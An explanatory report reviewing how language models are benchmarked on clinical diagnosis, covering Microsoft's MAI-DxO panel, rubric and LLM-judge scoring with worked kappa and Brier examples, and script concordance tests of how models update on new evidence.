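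Another language model scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct because the patient's treatment would be largely the same. The benchmark also charges $300 for each visit and an estimated US price for each test, which discourages players from ordering every test.

MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps the three likeliest diagnoses, with probabilities, and revises them after each finding.
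- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best separate those candidates.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the favourite and suggests tests that could rule it out.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests when they would be as informative.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the orders are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After debating, the panel asks another question, orders tests or gives its answer. Most of the panel's roles correspond to habits that research on diagnosis recommends to physicians.

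In one case, a patient hospitalised for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests costing $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO, running on the same model, included exposure to a toxin in the hospital among the possible causes from the start. When it asked about hand sanitiser, the patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis. The total cost was $795.

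Nori and colleagues' 2025 results show how much the panel added overall.

| Player | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians, no reference material | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

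A single panel barely improved o3's accuracy, and the gain could have been chance. The panel did save money, because the system got as much information from fewer or cheaper tests. Accuracy improved more for weaker models, and the average improvement across developers' models was 11 percentage points.

The 2026 paper used newer models and changed the conditions for physicians. MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the NEJM cases correctly, according to 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report. General physicians diagnosed 22% correctly without reference material and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. The paper also added cases based on records from a US emergency department, on which the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 gave the best results, and that most of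 the improvement came from the underlying models, though the panel added to it.

Microsoft put MAI-DxO's costs at a half to a third of a comparison figure, but news accounts differ on whether that figure was for physicians (IT之家) or existing AI systems (박). Reuters reports that the system's investigations cost less than the physicians'. All of these costs are estimated prices for hypothetical tests, and Nori and colleagues caution that they omit factors such as discomfort, risk and waiting time.

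The new conditions answer some complaints about the 2025 results. Nori and colleagues had barred physicians from looking anything up because the original cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer. Critics could fairly object that no physician works that way. Physicians who could search scored 14 points higher but were still 47 points behind, even though any who found the published case would have had an unfair advantage. The ban on searching therefore explains only a small part of the gap.

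The emergency cases address another complaint, that NEJM cases are chosen for being unusual. On these more ordinary cases, physicians scored more than twice as well as they had without references on the NEJM cases, and the system's lead fell from 61 points to 33. The benchmark's website (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, *SDBench*) describes these hospital records as close in form to discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves, so the gatekeeper is still answering from an account by someone who already knew how the case turned out.

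### Listing the possibilities

The study that is hardest on the models compared them with an answer key instead of with physicians. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The analysis ran from January to December 2025. Each case proceeded in stages, with questions about the differential diagnosis, tests, final diagnosis, treatment and miscellaneous topics. Many questions had several right answers, and the models had to give all of them.

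The LLMs did best on the final diagnosis, but most of them failed more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions. Rao and colleagues conclude that LLMs are prone to premature closure, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open and narrow them down as evidence arrives.

The failure rate is a poor measure of premature closure because a response counted as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. If the key lists five diseases, a model that names four of them fails, as does a model that names none. A model that names all five and adds a sixth fails too, although its mistake is the opposite of premature closure. Long lists are also harder to get completely right than a single final diagnosis.

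Rao and colleagues' other figures suggest a much smaller weakness. The models' overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%. In a statistical model of the same answers, accuracy on the differential was about 8 points lower than on choosing tests and about 21 points lower than on the final diagnosis. These figures are consistent with an 80% failure rate only if they gave credit for partly correct answers, so the models usually named much of the differential but seldom matched it exactly.

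Rao and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the 78.3% that o1-preview achieved on the NEJM cases, because the two studies used different scoring. Brodeur and colleagues checked whether the list of possible diagnoses included the patient's final diagnosis, while Rao and colleagues checked whether the list matched an expert's item for item.

To summarise each model in one number, Rao and colleagues invented the PrIME-LLM score. They draw a chart with five spokes, one for each type of question, and mark the model's accuracy along each spoke, from 0 at the centre to 1 at the rim. Joining the marks makes a five-sided shape. The score is the area of that shape divided by the area for a perfect model. If the accuracies in order around the chart are a, b, c, d and e, and the spokes are evenly spaced, this works out as

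score = (ab + bc + cd + de + ea) / 5

because each pair of neighbouring spokes encloses a triangle whose area depends on the product of the two accuracies. Grok 4 scored 0.78 and the older Gemini 1.5 Flash 0.64.

Rao and colleagues argue that the area of the radar chart rewards balanced ability and separates models that look alike on plain accuracy. But a model with the same accuracy on every spoke scores the square of that accuracy. Accuracies of 81% and 90% become 0.66 and 0.81, so most of the wider spread comes from squaring. The two measures also rank the models almost identically (rank correlation 0.98).

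The score doesn't always reward balance either. A model with 80% on all five types of question gets 0.64. A model with 100% on three types and 50% on the other two has the same average, but it gets 0.65 if the two weaker types are next to each other on the chart and 0.60 if they aren't. The score therefore depends partly on the order in which the researchers arranged the types, which is unrelated to a model's medical ability.

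Rao and colleagues left the optional reasoning settings and web search switched off, which probably also held the models back. Without the reasoning settings, some models couldn't work through a case at length before answering. They accept that their results describe a baseline, not the best the models could do. Medical students marked the answers, with one student marking each.

The larger problem is that Rao and colleagues tested no physicians, and they state that they didn't design the study to compare models with people. They therefore have no data on clinicians to support their claim that models handle uncertainty differently from clinicians. Physicians marked in the same way might also have failed most of the differential diagnosis questions. People also do better at the end of a case than at the start, as both physicians in the Boston emergency study did.

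Nori and colleagues provide more direct evidence of premature closure. In the cases they read where o3 and MAI-DxO disagreed, o3 alone often seemed stuck on its first impression, as it was with the antibiotic, while the MAI-DxO panel looked for evidence against its leading diagnosis and changed course. They were judging a rival to their own system, and they don't report how often this happened. Still, ordering a brain scan to pursue the wrong idea shows premature closure more clearly than an incomplete list does.

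### Were the physicians a fair comparison?

All 21 physicians in the 2025 MAI-DxO study were generalists, and 17 of them worked in primary care. In practice they would refer many of these patients to a specialist. IT之家 notes that the 2026 comparison had no specialists either. Nori and colleagues reply that no single doctor could master the full range of NEJM cases, and they ask whether a system with such broad knowledge should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team. The question is reasonable, but so far the systems have been compared only with single physicians. The results support the claim that these systems beat a generalist working alone on a specialist's problem, which matters a great deal where there is no specialist to refer to and less in a large teaching hospital.

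The comparison may also make the average physician look worse than they would be with a real patient. The physicians spent about 12 minutes on each case and were told to complete as many as they could, and nobody's health depended on the answer. Those who ordered more tests tended to be more accurate. Unlike a model, they could also have become bored by their thirty-sixth case. Haste is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though, because even the best physician reached only 41%.

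Many other comparisons show very little because they involve too few physicians or define the group too loosely. In *AgentClinic*, a benchmark based on interviewing simulated patients, Claude 3.5 Sonnet diagnosed 62.1% of cases, GPT-4 51.6% and human physicians 54%. Only three physicians took part, and the margin of error on their score was ±28.5 percentage points. *Performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet Compared to Human Readers* (Litwin and Parente, 2026) compared the model with whoever had answered the NEJM's online quiz. Across 20 cases, the model got about half right and outperformed these readers. When asked the same questions repeatedly, it was right every time on nine cases and wrong every time on ten, so a model's consistency is no sign that its answer is correct.

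The patients in the NEJM cases are also all ill, usually seriously, so Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure false alarms. A system that always suspects a rare disease would do well on this benchmark but cause a lot of needless worry and testing in an ordinary clinic.

Nearly all of the evidence is also limited to text. Brodeur and colleagues stress that clinicians use what they see and hear too, such as how distressed a patient is. In the MAI-DxO benchmark, a physician or AI system that orders a scan receives a written description of it. Rao and colleagues gave images to 18 of the models they tested, and several did better on the questions with images than on those without, but the questions with images may have been easier.

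Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that bold claims about Microsoft's MAI-DxO rested on work that hadn't been peer reviewed. That objection no longer applies, but a simulation doesn't establish whether patients would do better, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out. Microsoft announced the paper under the heading *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Its researchers plan to test the system next on triage in a Boston emergency department.

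Developers have already replaced every model in these studies with a stronger one. Brodeur and colleagues expect newer models to do at least as well as o1, and the improvement from GPT-4 to o1-preview to GPT-5.5 supports this. The accuracy figures are therefore more likely to understate than overstate what the best current systems can do on the same cases. Newer models won't fix the marking schemes or the choice of physicians, though, and a test without healthy patients still can't measure how often a model raises false alarms.

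## How is the quality of written clinical reasoning scored?

A physician or a language model scores written clinical reasoning by comparing it with a rubric (a list of criteria) or with an expert's reasoning about the same case. Graders agree fairly well about what a response contains, such as a drug dose, but less about what is missing and how much it matters. They assess only the text, so even a perfect score doesn't show how the answer was reached.

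### Marking schemes made for trainees

Medical teachers faced this problem first, because they had to judge students' reasoning from their hospital admission notes. In 2015, Baker and colleagues published IDEA, a tool for assessing the reasoning in these notes. Jiang and colleagues, whose review covers rubrics for both people and models, list its four parts: an interpretive summary of the case, a differential diagnosis, an explanation of the reasoning, and the alternatives.

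Different raters using IDEA often gave the same note different scores. Researchers measure agreement between raters with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the notes rather than from the raters. An ICC of 1 means perfect reliability. IDEA's ICC was 0.53 for reporting, 0.64 for diagnostic reasoning and 0.63 for decision-making, which is good enough for giving a student feedback but not for deciding who passes. A 2022 revision, R-IDEA, kept the four parts and had an ICC of 0.84.

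In Brodeur and colleagues' study, OpenAI's o1-preview earned full marks on the R-IDEA scale for 78 of 80 responses. This shows that the model wrote down its reasoning more thoroughly than the physicians did, but little else, because R-IDEA measures documentation. A busy trainee may consider an alternative diagnosis, not record it, and lose marks, while a language model has no such reason to be brief. Because nearly every o1-preview response scored at the top of the scale, R-IDEA also can't distinguish it from the stronger models that followed.

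A finer scale might better distinguish between strong answers. In *Clinical Evaluation of the Clinical Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Yano, Kakizaki and colleagues (2026) divided nine kidney cases into nine reasoning steps, from summarising the patient to planning for deterioration. Four kidney specialists scored each step for four models. The models did worst on the initial differential diagnosis and the treatment plan. But the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which measures the reliability of the scores, was only 0.36 even when the four specialists' scores were combined. This may be partly because the models' answers were similar in quality, which leaves less real variation to detect.

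### Comparing a model's steps with an expert's

Another method is to write good reasoning for each case in advance and measure how much of it the model reproduces. MedR-Bench does this for 1,453 cases from published case reports, 957 on diagnosis and 496 on treatment. An automated evaluator checks whether the model's steps are factually correct, contribute something new, and cover the reasoning in the report. Jiang and colleagues report that the steps were mostly accurate, but that the models left out critical ones.

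A sound argument may lose marks under this method if it isn't in the case report. Physicians also write case reports after they know the diagnosis, so the reference reasoning is tidier than anyone's thinking was during the case.

*Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 difficult questions from existing medical datasets. Ten medical experts agreed on the reasoning steps for each question, and an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output) compared the tested model's reasoning with those steps.

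The judge's scores matched human experts' scores much more closely when it was given the experts' steps. With the steps, the correlation was between 0.68 and 0.87, depending on the model being graded. Without them, it was between 0.01 and 0.27. The unaided judge apparently gave reasoning high scores for sounding right. Its average score for each model was between 0.82 and 0.91, while the human experts' averages ranged from 0.45 to 0.76.

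A high correlation doesn't guarantee agreement, since a judge that scored every response 20 points above the experts would still correlate perfectly with them. Here the average scores were also close. The experts gave the weakest model 0.453 and the strongest 0.759, and the judge, when given the experts' steps, gave them 0.482 and 0.769. The judge took about 52 minutes to do work that took the experts 62 hours. The choice of judge still matters, because small models gave scores that were far too high. On one set of responses, large judges gave scores between 0.52 and 0.55, and small ones between 0.70 and 0.89.

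The fairly small MedGemma-27B ranked first, ahead of OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1. This ranking may partly reflect how much of its reasoning each model writes out.

### HealthBench and its successors

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) scores responses against criteria written for each conversation instead of reference reasoning. A team of 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 realistic health conversations. TechRound reports that each criterion is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty for harmful content. GPT-4.1 checks which criteria a response meets, and the response's score is its net points divided by the points available.

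HealthBench's criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and following instructions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Reasoning isn't a separate category, so a response can score well by giving the right advice without explaining it. A HealthBench score is therefore better evidence about the advice than about the reasoning.

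HealthBench scores rose quickly at first. OpenAI reported 32.0% for GPT-4o, 59.8% for o3 and 67.2% for GPT-5 with its reasoning mode on. On HealthBench Hard, the same models scored 0%, 31.6% and 46.2%.

Later scores are harder to compare with these. Long answers tend to meet more criteria, so OpenAI began adjusting scores for length. The highest adjusted score listed in LLMReference's *HealthBench* in June 2026 was 57.0, for a preview of GPT-5.6. Its unadjusted score was 55.6, well below GPT-5's. The lower score is unlikely to reflect weaker medical knowledge. Much of the drop may be due to brevity, since GPT-5.6's answers averaged only 1,764 characters.

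A successor, HealthBench Professional, uses tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT at work, such as questions about a patient's care, documentation and medical research. At least three physicians wrote and revised the criteria for each task, according to Wizwand's *HealthBench Professional*. Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)* lists OpenAI's results: 59 for the version of ChatGPT made for clinicians, 48.1 for GPT-5.4, 47 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 43.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for its own leading models, so if the selection affected this comparison, it should have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

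OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the safety report for its October models, still has a section on the original HealthBench, along with one on the newer MentalHealthBench. OpenAI built MentalHealthBench with more than 80 licensed mental health experts, according to its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026).

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians agreed with each other 55% to 75% of the time on whether a response met a HealthBench criterion, and that the model grader's judgments matched theirs about as often. Most of the variation (81.8%) was specific to individual cases and unexplained. General differences between physicians, such as how strict they were, accounted for only 2.4%, so replacing a harsh grader would do little to reduce the disagreement.

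### When a good total hides a dangerous omission

Suppose the woman with her leg in plaster had asked a chatbot about her breathlessness before going to hospital. A rubric gives 5 points for telling her to get emergency care at once and 1 point for each of 20 useful details. A reply that says only "call an ambulance now" could save her life but scores 5/25 (20%), while a reply with every detail but no advice to seek emergency care scores 20/25 (80%).

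Giving the emergency advice a larger weight would help, but a long enough list of details could still outweigh it. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend capping the score of any response that misses a safety-critical item. With a cap of 10%, the detailed reply would score below the short one. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with up to 30 criteria per case, instead gives no credit to a response that meets fewer than 10. This penalises answers that cover too little, but a response could meet 29 criteria, miss the critical one and keep its score.

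*A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) found omissions of this kind in three leading models. Clinicians wrote five difficult scenarios, an ideal answer to each, and 184 criteria weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). The table shows the share of criteria each model met. It leaves out the only criterion weighted 2, which all three models met.

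| Weight | Number of criteria | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT 5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (trivial) | 10 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 44 | 27.3% | 34.1% | 45.5% |
| 4 | 21 | 23.8% | 38.1% | 38.1% |
| 5 (critical) | 108 | 32.4% | 32.4% | 41.7% |

In one scenario, a patient was admitted to hospital with heart failure. A blood marker of heart strain then fell from 1,240 to 680, which was evidence that the patient was no longer overloaded with fluid. None of the models used the fall as evidence against the original diagnosis. In another scenario, a patient with a ruptured aorta was about to be transferred to a different hospital. If the patient's heart stopped on the way, resuscitation would almost certainly fail, but no model stated clearly that staff shouldn't attempt it.

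The models met critical criteria about as often as those weighted 3 or 4, so the table doesn't quite show the "inversion of clinical priority" that Ismail and colleagues describe. The models did noticeably better only on the trivial criteria, and there are just ten of those. Many of the ten probably concern format, since the models met nearly all the criteria for style and following instructions. The results support the simpler conclusion that the models were much better at producing the requested document than at filling it with the right clinical content.

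The low pass rates also depend on how Ismail and colleagues chose the scenarios. They kept a scenario only if the models' average score was below 60%. One of the five scenarios accounts for 33 of the 55 critical criteria that every model missed. It involves a woman, pregnant with twins, who had pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy) and severe asthma. Without this scenario, the share of critical criteria that every model missed falls from 51% to 31% (22 of 70).

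That scenario also shows how much the wording of a criterion can affect the score. The rubric required the models to describe labetalol, a blood pressure drug, as a relative contraindication in asthma, meaning that its benefits may still outweigh the risk. All three models called it contraindicated. The criterion is clinically reasonable, but the models failed it even though they recognized the risk, because they hadn't weighed that risk against the danger of leaving her blood pressure untreated.

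### How far to trust an LLM judge

Physicians can't mark tens of thousands of responses, so most large benchmarks rely on LLM judges. Researchers often defend a judge by reporting how often it agrees with a physician. This can be misleading, because two graders who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

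A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose a physician and an LLM judge each mark the same 100 responses as safe or unsafe. They agree on 87, passing 84 and failing 3. But the judge passes 11 of the 14 responses that the physician fails, and fails 2 of the 86 that the physician passes.

The judge and the physician agreed on 87 of the 100 responses, but the judge passed 95 and the physician passed 86, so they would often have agreed by chance. If each had assigned those verdicts at random, both would have passed a response 0.95 × 0.86 = 81.7% of the time and both would have failed it 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.7% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 82.4%, and kappa is (0.87 − 0.824)/(1 − 0.824) = 0.26. The low kappa reflects a real failure, since the judge caught only 3 of the 14 responses the physician found unsafe.

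If both graders had passed half the responses, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 87% would have given a kappa of 0.74. *Measuring agreement among several raters* explains that kappa can also be low despite high observed agreement if one verdict is very common. Researchers should therefore report the four counts as well as kappa.

Outside medicine, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers. Raw agreement with people was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. A judge with 85% agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. Chance probably explains only part of that gap, because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. With no ties and two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would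 mean a kappa of 0.70.

They also warn that a judge can be consistent but biased. Two of the judges gave almost the same verdicts when they repeated the task, yet clearly favored an answer because of its position in the pair. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent, but its verdicts would not depend on the quality of the answers.

Ismail and colleagues report 92.8% to 94.6% agreement between their LLM judges and the experts, but no kappa. The experts marked 38% of the items as met. If the judges marked a similar share, chance agreement was about 53%, and we estimate kappa at roughly 0.85 to 0.89. That is excellent, but probably inflated, because experts reviewed an item again whenever at least two of the three judges disagreed with them.

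LLM judges do well on some medical tasks. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median kappa of 0.78 across ten studies. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* looked at patients' questions about surgery, and its judge reached 93.1% agreement with physicians and a kappa of 0.85.

LLM judges agree less on criteria that require clinical judgement. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) measured agreement among three LLM judges using a statistic similar to kappa. Agreement was about 0.7 on whether a response gave a dose, which the judges could tell from the wording, but only 0.31 on overconfident claims and 0.19 on high-risk medicines.

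LLM judges are particularly weak at catching omissions, which matters because models' reasoning so often fails by leaving something out. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a study of answers to eye-care questions, agreement between an LLM judge and a senior ophthalmologist had a kappa of 0.79 for accuracy but only 0.44 for completeness. A grader can check a claim by reading it, but has to know what the answer should contain to notice an omission. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that judges of AI-written clinical notes also miss omissions.

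A detailed rubric can help graders agree. In the same study, two models from one family had a kappa of only 0.18 when they graded the severity of errors without a rubric, while two models from different families had a kappa of 0.66 with a rubric. Jiang and colleagues recommend splitting broad ratings into yes-or-no questions, which made judges agree more in research on general writing.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that rewording rubrics more clearly, without using human verdicts as a guide, made LLM judges agree more with each other but not with people. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), GPT-5.5 as sole judge of 50 responses had a kappa of 0.26 with the stricter of two clinicians and accepted 17 responses that the clinician rejected. Requiring unanimous approval from four different judges roughly halved those errors. The two clinicians had a kappa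 of 0.47 with each other, so no judge could have matched both of them closely.

Agha and colleagues plan a stricter test of their instrument, REACT-AI. Human raters and LLM judges will score clinical reasoning in 13 subdomains, using written descriptions of each score, and no model will mark a response from its own family. Agha and colleagues will use the LLM judges on a large scale only if the judges' agreement with human experts reaches a kappa of at least 0.60 and an ICC above 0.75. The bar is high, since clinicians who scored human trainees with the tool's predecessor had a kappa of 0.56.

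The rule about families is a sensible precaution, though the evidence for favouritism is mixed. Agha and colleagues cite work in which favouritism shifted scores on a medical benchmark by up to 10 points. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) estimated that judges favoured exam questions written by models from their own family by 0 to 11 points, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

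A more direct way to check a scoring method is to add errors to good reasoning and see whether the score falls. In *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026) change a number, swap two steps or delete a key finding, then have an LLM score the result again. The false claim about clots staying on one side of the body would be a good test of this kind because it reads smoothly.

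### Do matching scores rule out pattern matching?

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on the records of 300 patients from a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Pairs of specialists agreed on a reference diagnosis for each patient. Three LLM judges scored the models' diagnoses, differentials, reasoning and safety from 1 to 5. All ten models did better on average than the diagnoses the ward doctors had recorded.

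Across 3,033 responses, the scores for diagnosis and reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.85 and never differed by three points or more. Bassett and colleagues conclude that this "rules out superficial pattern-matching diagnosis".

A model's rationale scores can rise and fall with its diagnostic accuracy, as they did in the study, even if the rationale played no part in reaching the diagnosis. Suppose a model recognised diseases only by matching familiar combinations of findings, then wrote a rationale to fit the disease it had named. The rationale would score well when the diagnosis was correct, because it would give the standard reasons for that disease, and badly when the diagnosis was wrong, because it would argue for the wrong disease.

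The marking procedure would also have brought the scores closer together. The judges saw the model's response and the reference standard, but not the patient's record or the specialists' reasoning. They couldn't check whether the findings in a rationale were real, so they could judge it by little except whether it led to the right diagnosis. Zhou and colleagues, whose judge could compare models' reasoning with experts', found that models' reasoning scores and accuracy often diverged. They describe one case in which flawed reasoning led to a correct answer.

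The judges' reasoning scores also matched the specialists' only roughly, with a kappa of 0.40. Specialists agreed no better with each other. A second panel of specialists rescored 30 of the responses and had a kappa of 0.31 with the first.

Even the reference diagnoses were open to doubt, and a model loses marks for a correct diagnosis if the reference is wrong. Senior specialists re-examined 20 cases in which the models and the original panel disagreed most. When the judges used the senior specialists' diagnoses as the reference, nine of the ten models scored higher than the original panel. However, these cases weren't typical, and the senior specialists had seen both sets of diagnoses.

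### What a score for the text leaves out

Jiang and colleagues found no instrument that covers all of clinical reasoning. One gap is that none of the benchmarks they reviewed tests whether a model correctly treats a later entry in a hospital record as replacing an earlier one, such as when a test in June rules out a penicillin allergy suspected in March. Another gap is how a model revises its beliefs, which a single response to a fixed case can't show. The script concordance test measures revision directly, but it uses set questions rather than free text.

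Jiang and colleagues propose a rubric that combines more of these elements. It has seven domains, each scored from 1 to 5, and a separate flag for safety-critical errors, so that good communication can't offset a dangerous mistake. A correct answer with invalid reasoning should score poorly for reasoning. Nobody has yet tested whether raters using the rubric agree with each other or whether its scores predict anything useful.

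Jiang and colleagues also caution that a score from it would be a judgement of one response to one case and prompt, not evidence of general clinical competence or benefit to patients. The score also would not show that the model had used the reasoning it wrote down.

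## Do AI systems change their conclusions when the evidence changes?

AI systems usually change their conclusions in the right direction when the evidence changes. In tests published in 2025 and 2026, language models raised their estimate of a disease's probability when a finding supported the diagnosis and lowered it when a finding counted against it. They were worse at judging how much to change the estimate. Some reacted to findings that should have made no difference, missed a detail that changed the diagnosis, or restated as definite something a doctor had called "possible". The newest models in these tests were GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which stronger models have since replaced.

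### The script concordance test

Medical schools already test this skill with the script concordance test (SCT). The candidate reads a short case and a hypothesis, then learns one new finding and rates how it affects the hypothesis, from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no difference) to +2 (much more likely). *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* explains that the score depends on how well the candidate's ratings agree with those of an expert panel.

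For the woman with her leg in plaster, before her scan, the hypothesis is a clot in the lung and the new finding is a pulse of 105. A clot can make the heart beat faster, but so can pain or fear. If 15 experts rate this finding, the usual method divides the number who chose each rating by the number who chose the most popular one.

| Rating | Experts who chose it | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 2 | 2/9 = 0.22 |
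| +1 | 9 | 9/9 = 1 |
| 0 | 4 | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| −1 or −2 | 0 | 0 |

An SCT score isn't the percentage of questions answered correctly, because the credits allow for disagreement among the experts. The 15 experts would average 0.75 on this item, since six of them disagreed with the majority.

The method can reward a candidate who ignores the new finding, since always answering 0 would earn 0.44 here. It also measures agreement with experts rather than accuracy. The survey of 553 US practitioners found that physicians estimate probabilities badly, so a model that applied Bayes' rule perfectly could lose marks.

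McCoy, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning*, gave ten models 750 script concordance test (SCT) questions from ten collections. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* lists five of the scores: 67.8% for OpenAI's o3, the highest of the ten, 63.9% for GPT-4o, 58.2% for o1-preview, 55.5% for DeepSeek R1 and 52.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models usually score much higher on multiple-choice medical exams.

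The study compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. News accounts of the result differ. The abstract of the study's preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, reports that models matched or beat students on several of the exams but fell short of senior residents and attending physicians. The preprint covered only four models, but PcMED Project gives the same ranking for the reasoning models in the final paper.

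The models chose −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, based on an interview with McCoy, reports that 30% of the questions introduced an irrelevant finding and that the models treated it as significant about 90% of the time. If o3 did the same, this error made it miss the best answer on about 27% of all questions. That could explain much of the 32 points it lost, but the exact share can't be calculated because the scoring gave partial credit. Jiang and colleagues connect this pattern with the premature closure that Rao and colleagues reported, though Rao's all-or-nothing marking makes that comparison shaky.

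According to the University of Alberta press release *Doctors still outperform AI in clinical reasoning, study shows* (2025), some recent improvements in AI reasoning have made the overconfidence worse. The scores only partly support this. Three of the reasoning models scored lower than GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, but o3, which is a reasoning model, scored highest.

### Updating on emergency patients

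McCoy's questions are public, but nobody seems to have published a rerun on 2026 models. The closest later test is *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025), whose May 2026 revision includes GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5. It uses new questions and different scoring, so its results don't show whether models have improved on McCoy's test.

Emergency physicians wrote 194 cases from real patients' records. Each case starts with several possible diagnoses and then reveals evidence in stages, such as a blood result followed by a scan. At each stage the model rates the new evidence from −2 to +2 and ranks the diagnoses again. Two physicians independently rated the same 787 items, and a third settled their disagreements.

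Mehandru and colleagues scored the ratings with weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more than small ones. If the physicians chose +2, a model that chose +1 made a quarter of an error, and one that chose −2 made a full error. Seven of the eight models scored between 0.65 and 0.69, and the small model Phi-4 scored 0.54. These are respectable scores, but there is no weighted kappa between the two physicians to compare them with. The physicians chose exactly the same rating 52.6% of the time, but that figure gives no credit for close ratings.

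The models still did worse than the physicians on the final rankings, which allow a better comparison. The two physicians' rankings had a correlation of 0.77 with each other, whereas the models' rankings had correlations of 0.44 to 0.63 with the agreed ranking.

Extra reasoning didn't help. GPT-5.2 did about as well with its thinking mode as without it, and Claude 4.5 ranked the diagnoses slightly worse when thinking, with an average correlation across the stages of 0.59 instead of 0.64. Mehandru and colleagues didn't vary how long the models could think, so letting them think longer might have changed this.

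The models also differed in how often they answered 0, which means leaving a diagnosis unchanged. GPT-5.2 Thinking made 323 ratings other than 0, and Claude 4.5 Thinking made 737. Not all newer models therefore share the reluctance to answer 0 that McCoy and colleagues found.

Mehandru and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the evidence accumulated, and they suggest that early mistakes carried over into later stages. But seven of the eight models chose the right diagnosis more often when they worked through the evidence in stages than when they received it all at once. GPT-5.2 Thinking, for example, was right in 70.1% of cases in stages and 61.9% with all the evidence at once. This counts against the suggested explanation, although early mistakes could still have carried over if some other effect of working in stages outweighed them.

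In a further experiment, the models also received a physician's explanation of what each finding meant. GPT-5.2 Thinking's accuracy rose to 85.6%, which Mehandru and colleagues take as a sign that the models lacked reasoning skill more than medical knowledge. But some explanations nearly stated the answer, such as one that described a clot in the lung as the least likely diagnosis. Mehandru and colleagues accept that the explanations may have helped partly by showing the models what information mattered.

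### What a model's confidence is worth

A model that updates well should also be more confident when the evidence is stronger. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. A model that gives each of ten diagnoses a 90% probability and gets six right is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

The Brier score measures this kind of error. For each answer, take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong), square it, and average the results. Lower scores are better. Here the score is

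(6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33

If the model had given a confidence of 60% every time, it would have scored 0.24. Giving 50% every time always scores 0.25, which is still better than the model's score with 90% confidence.

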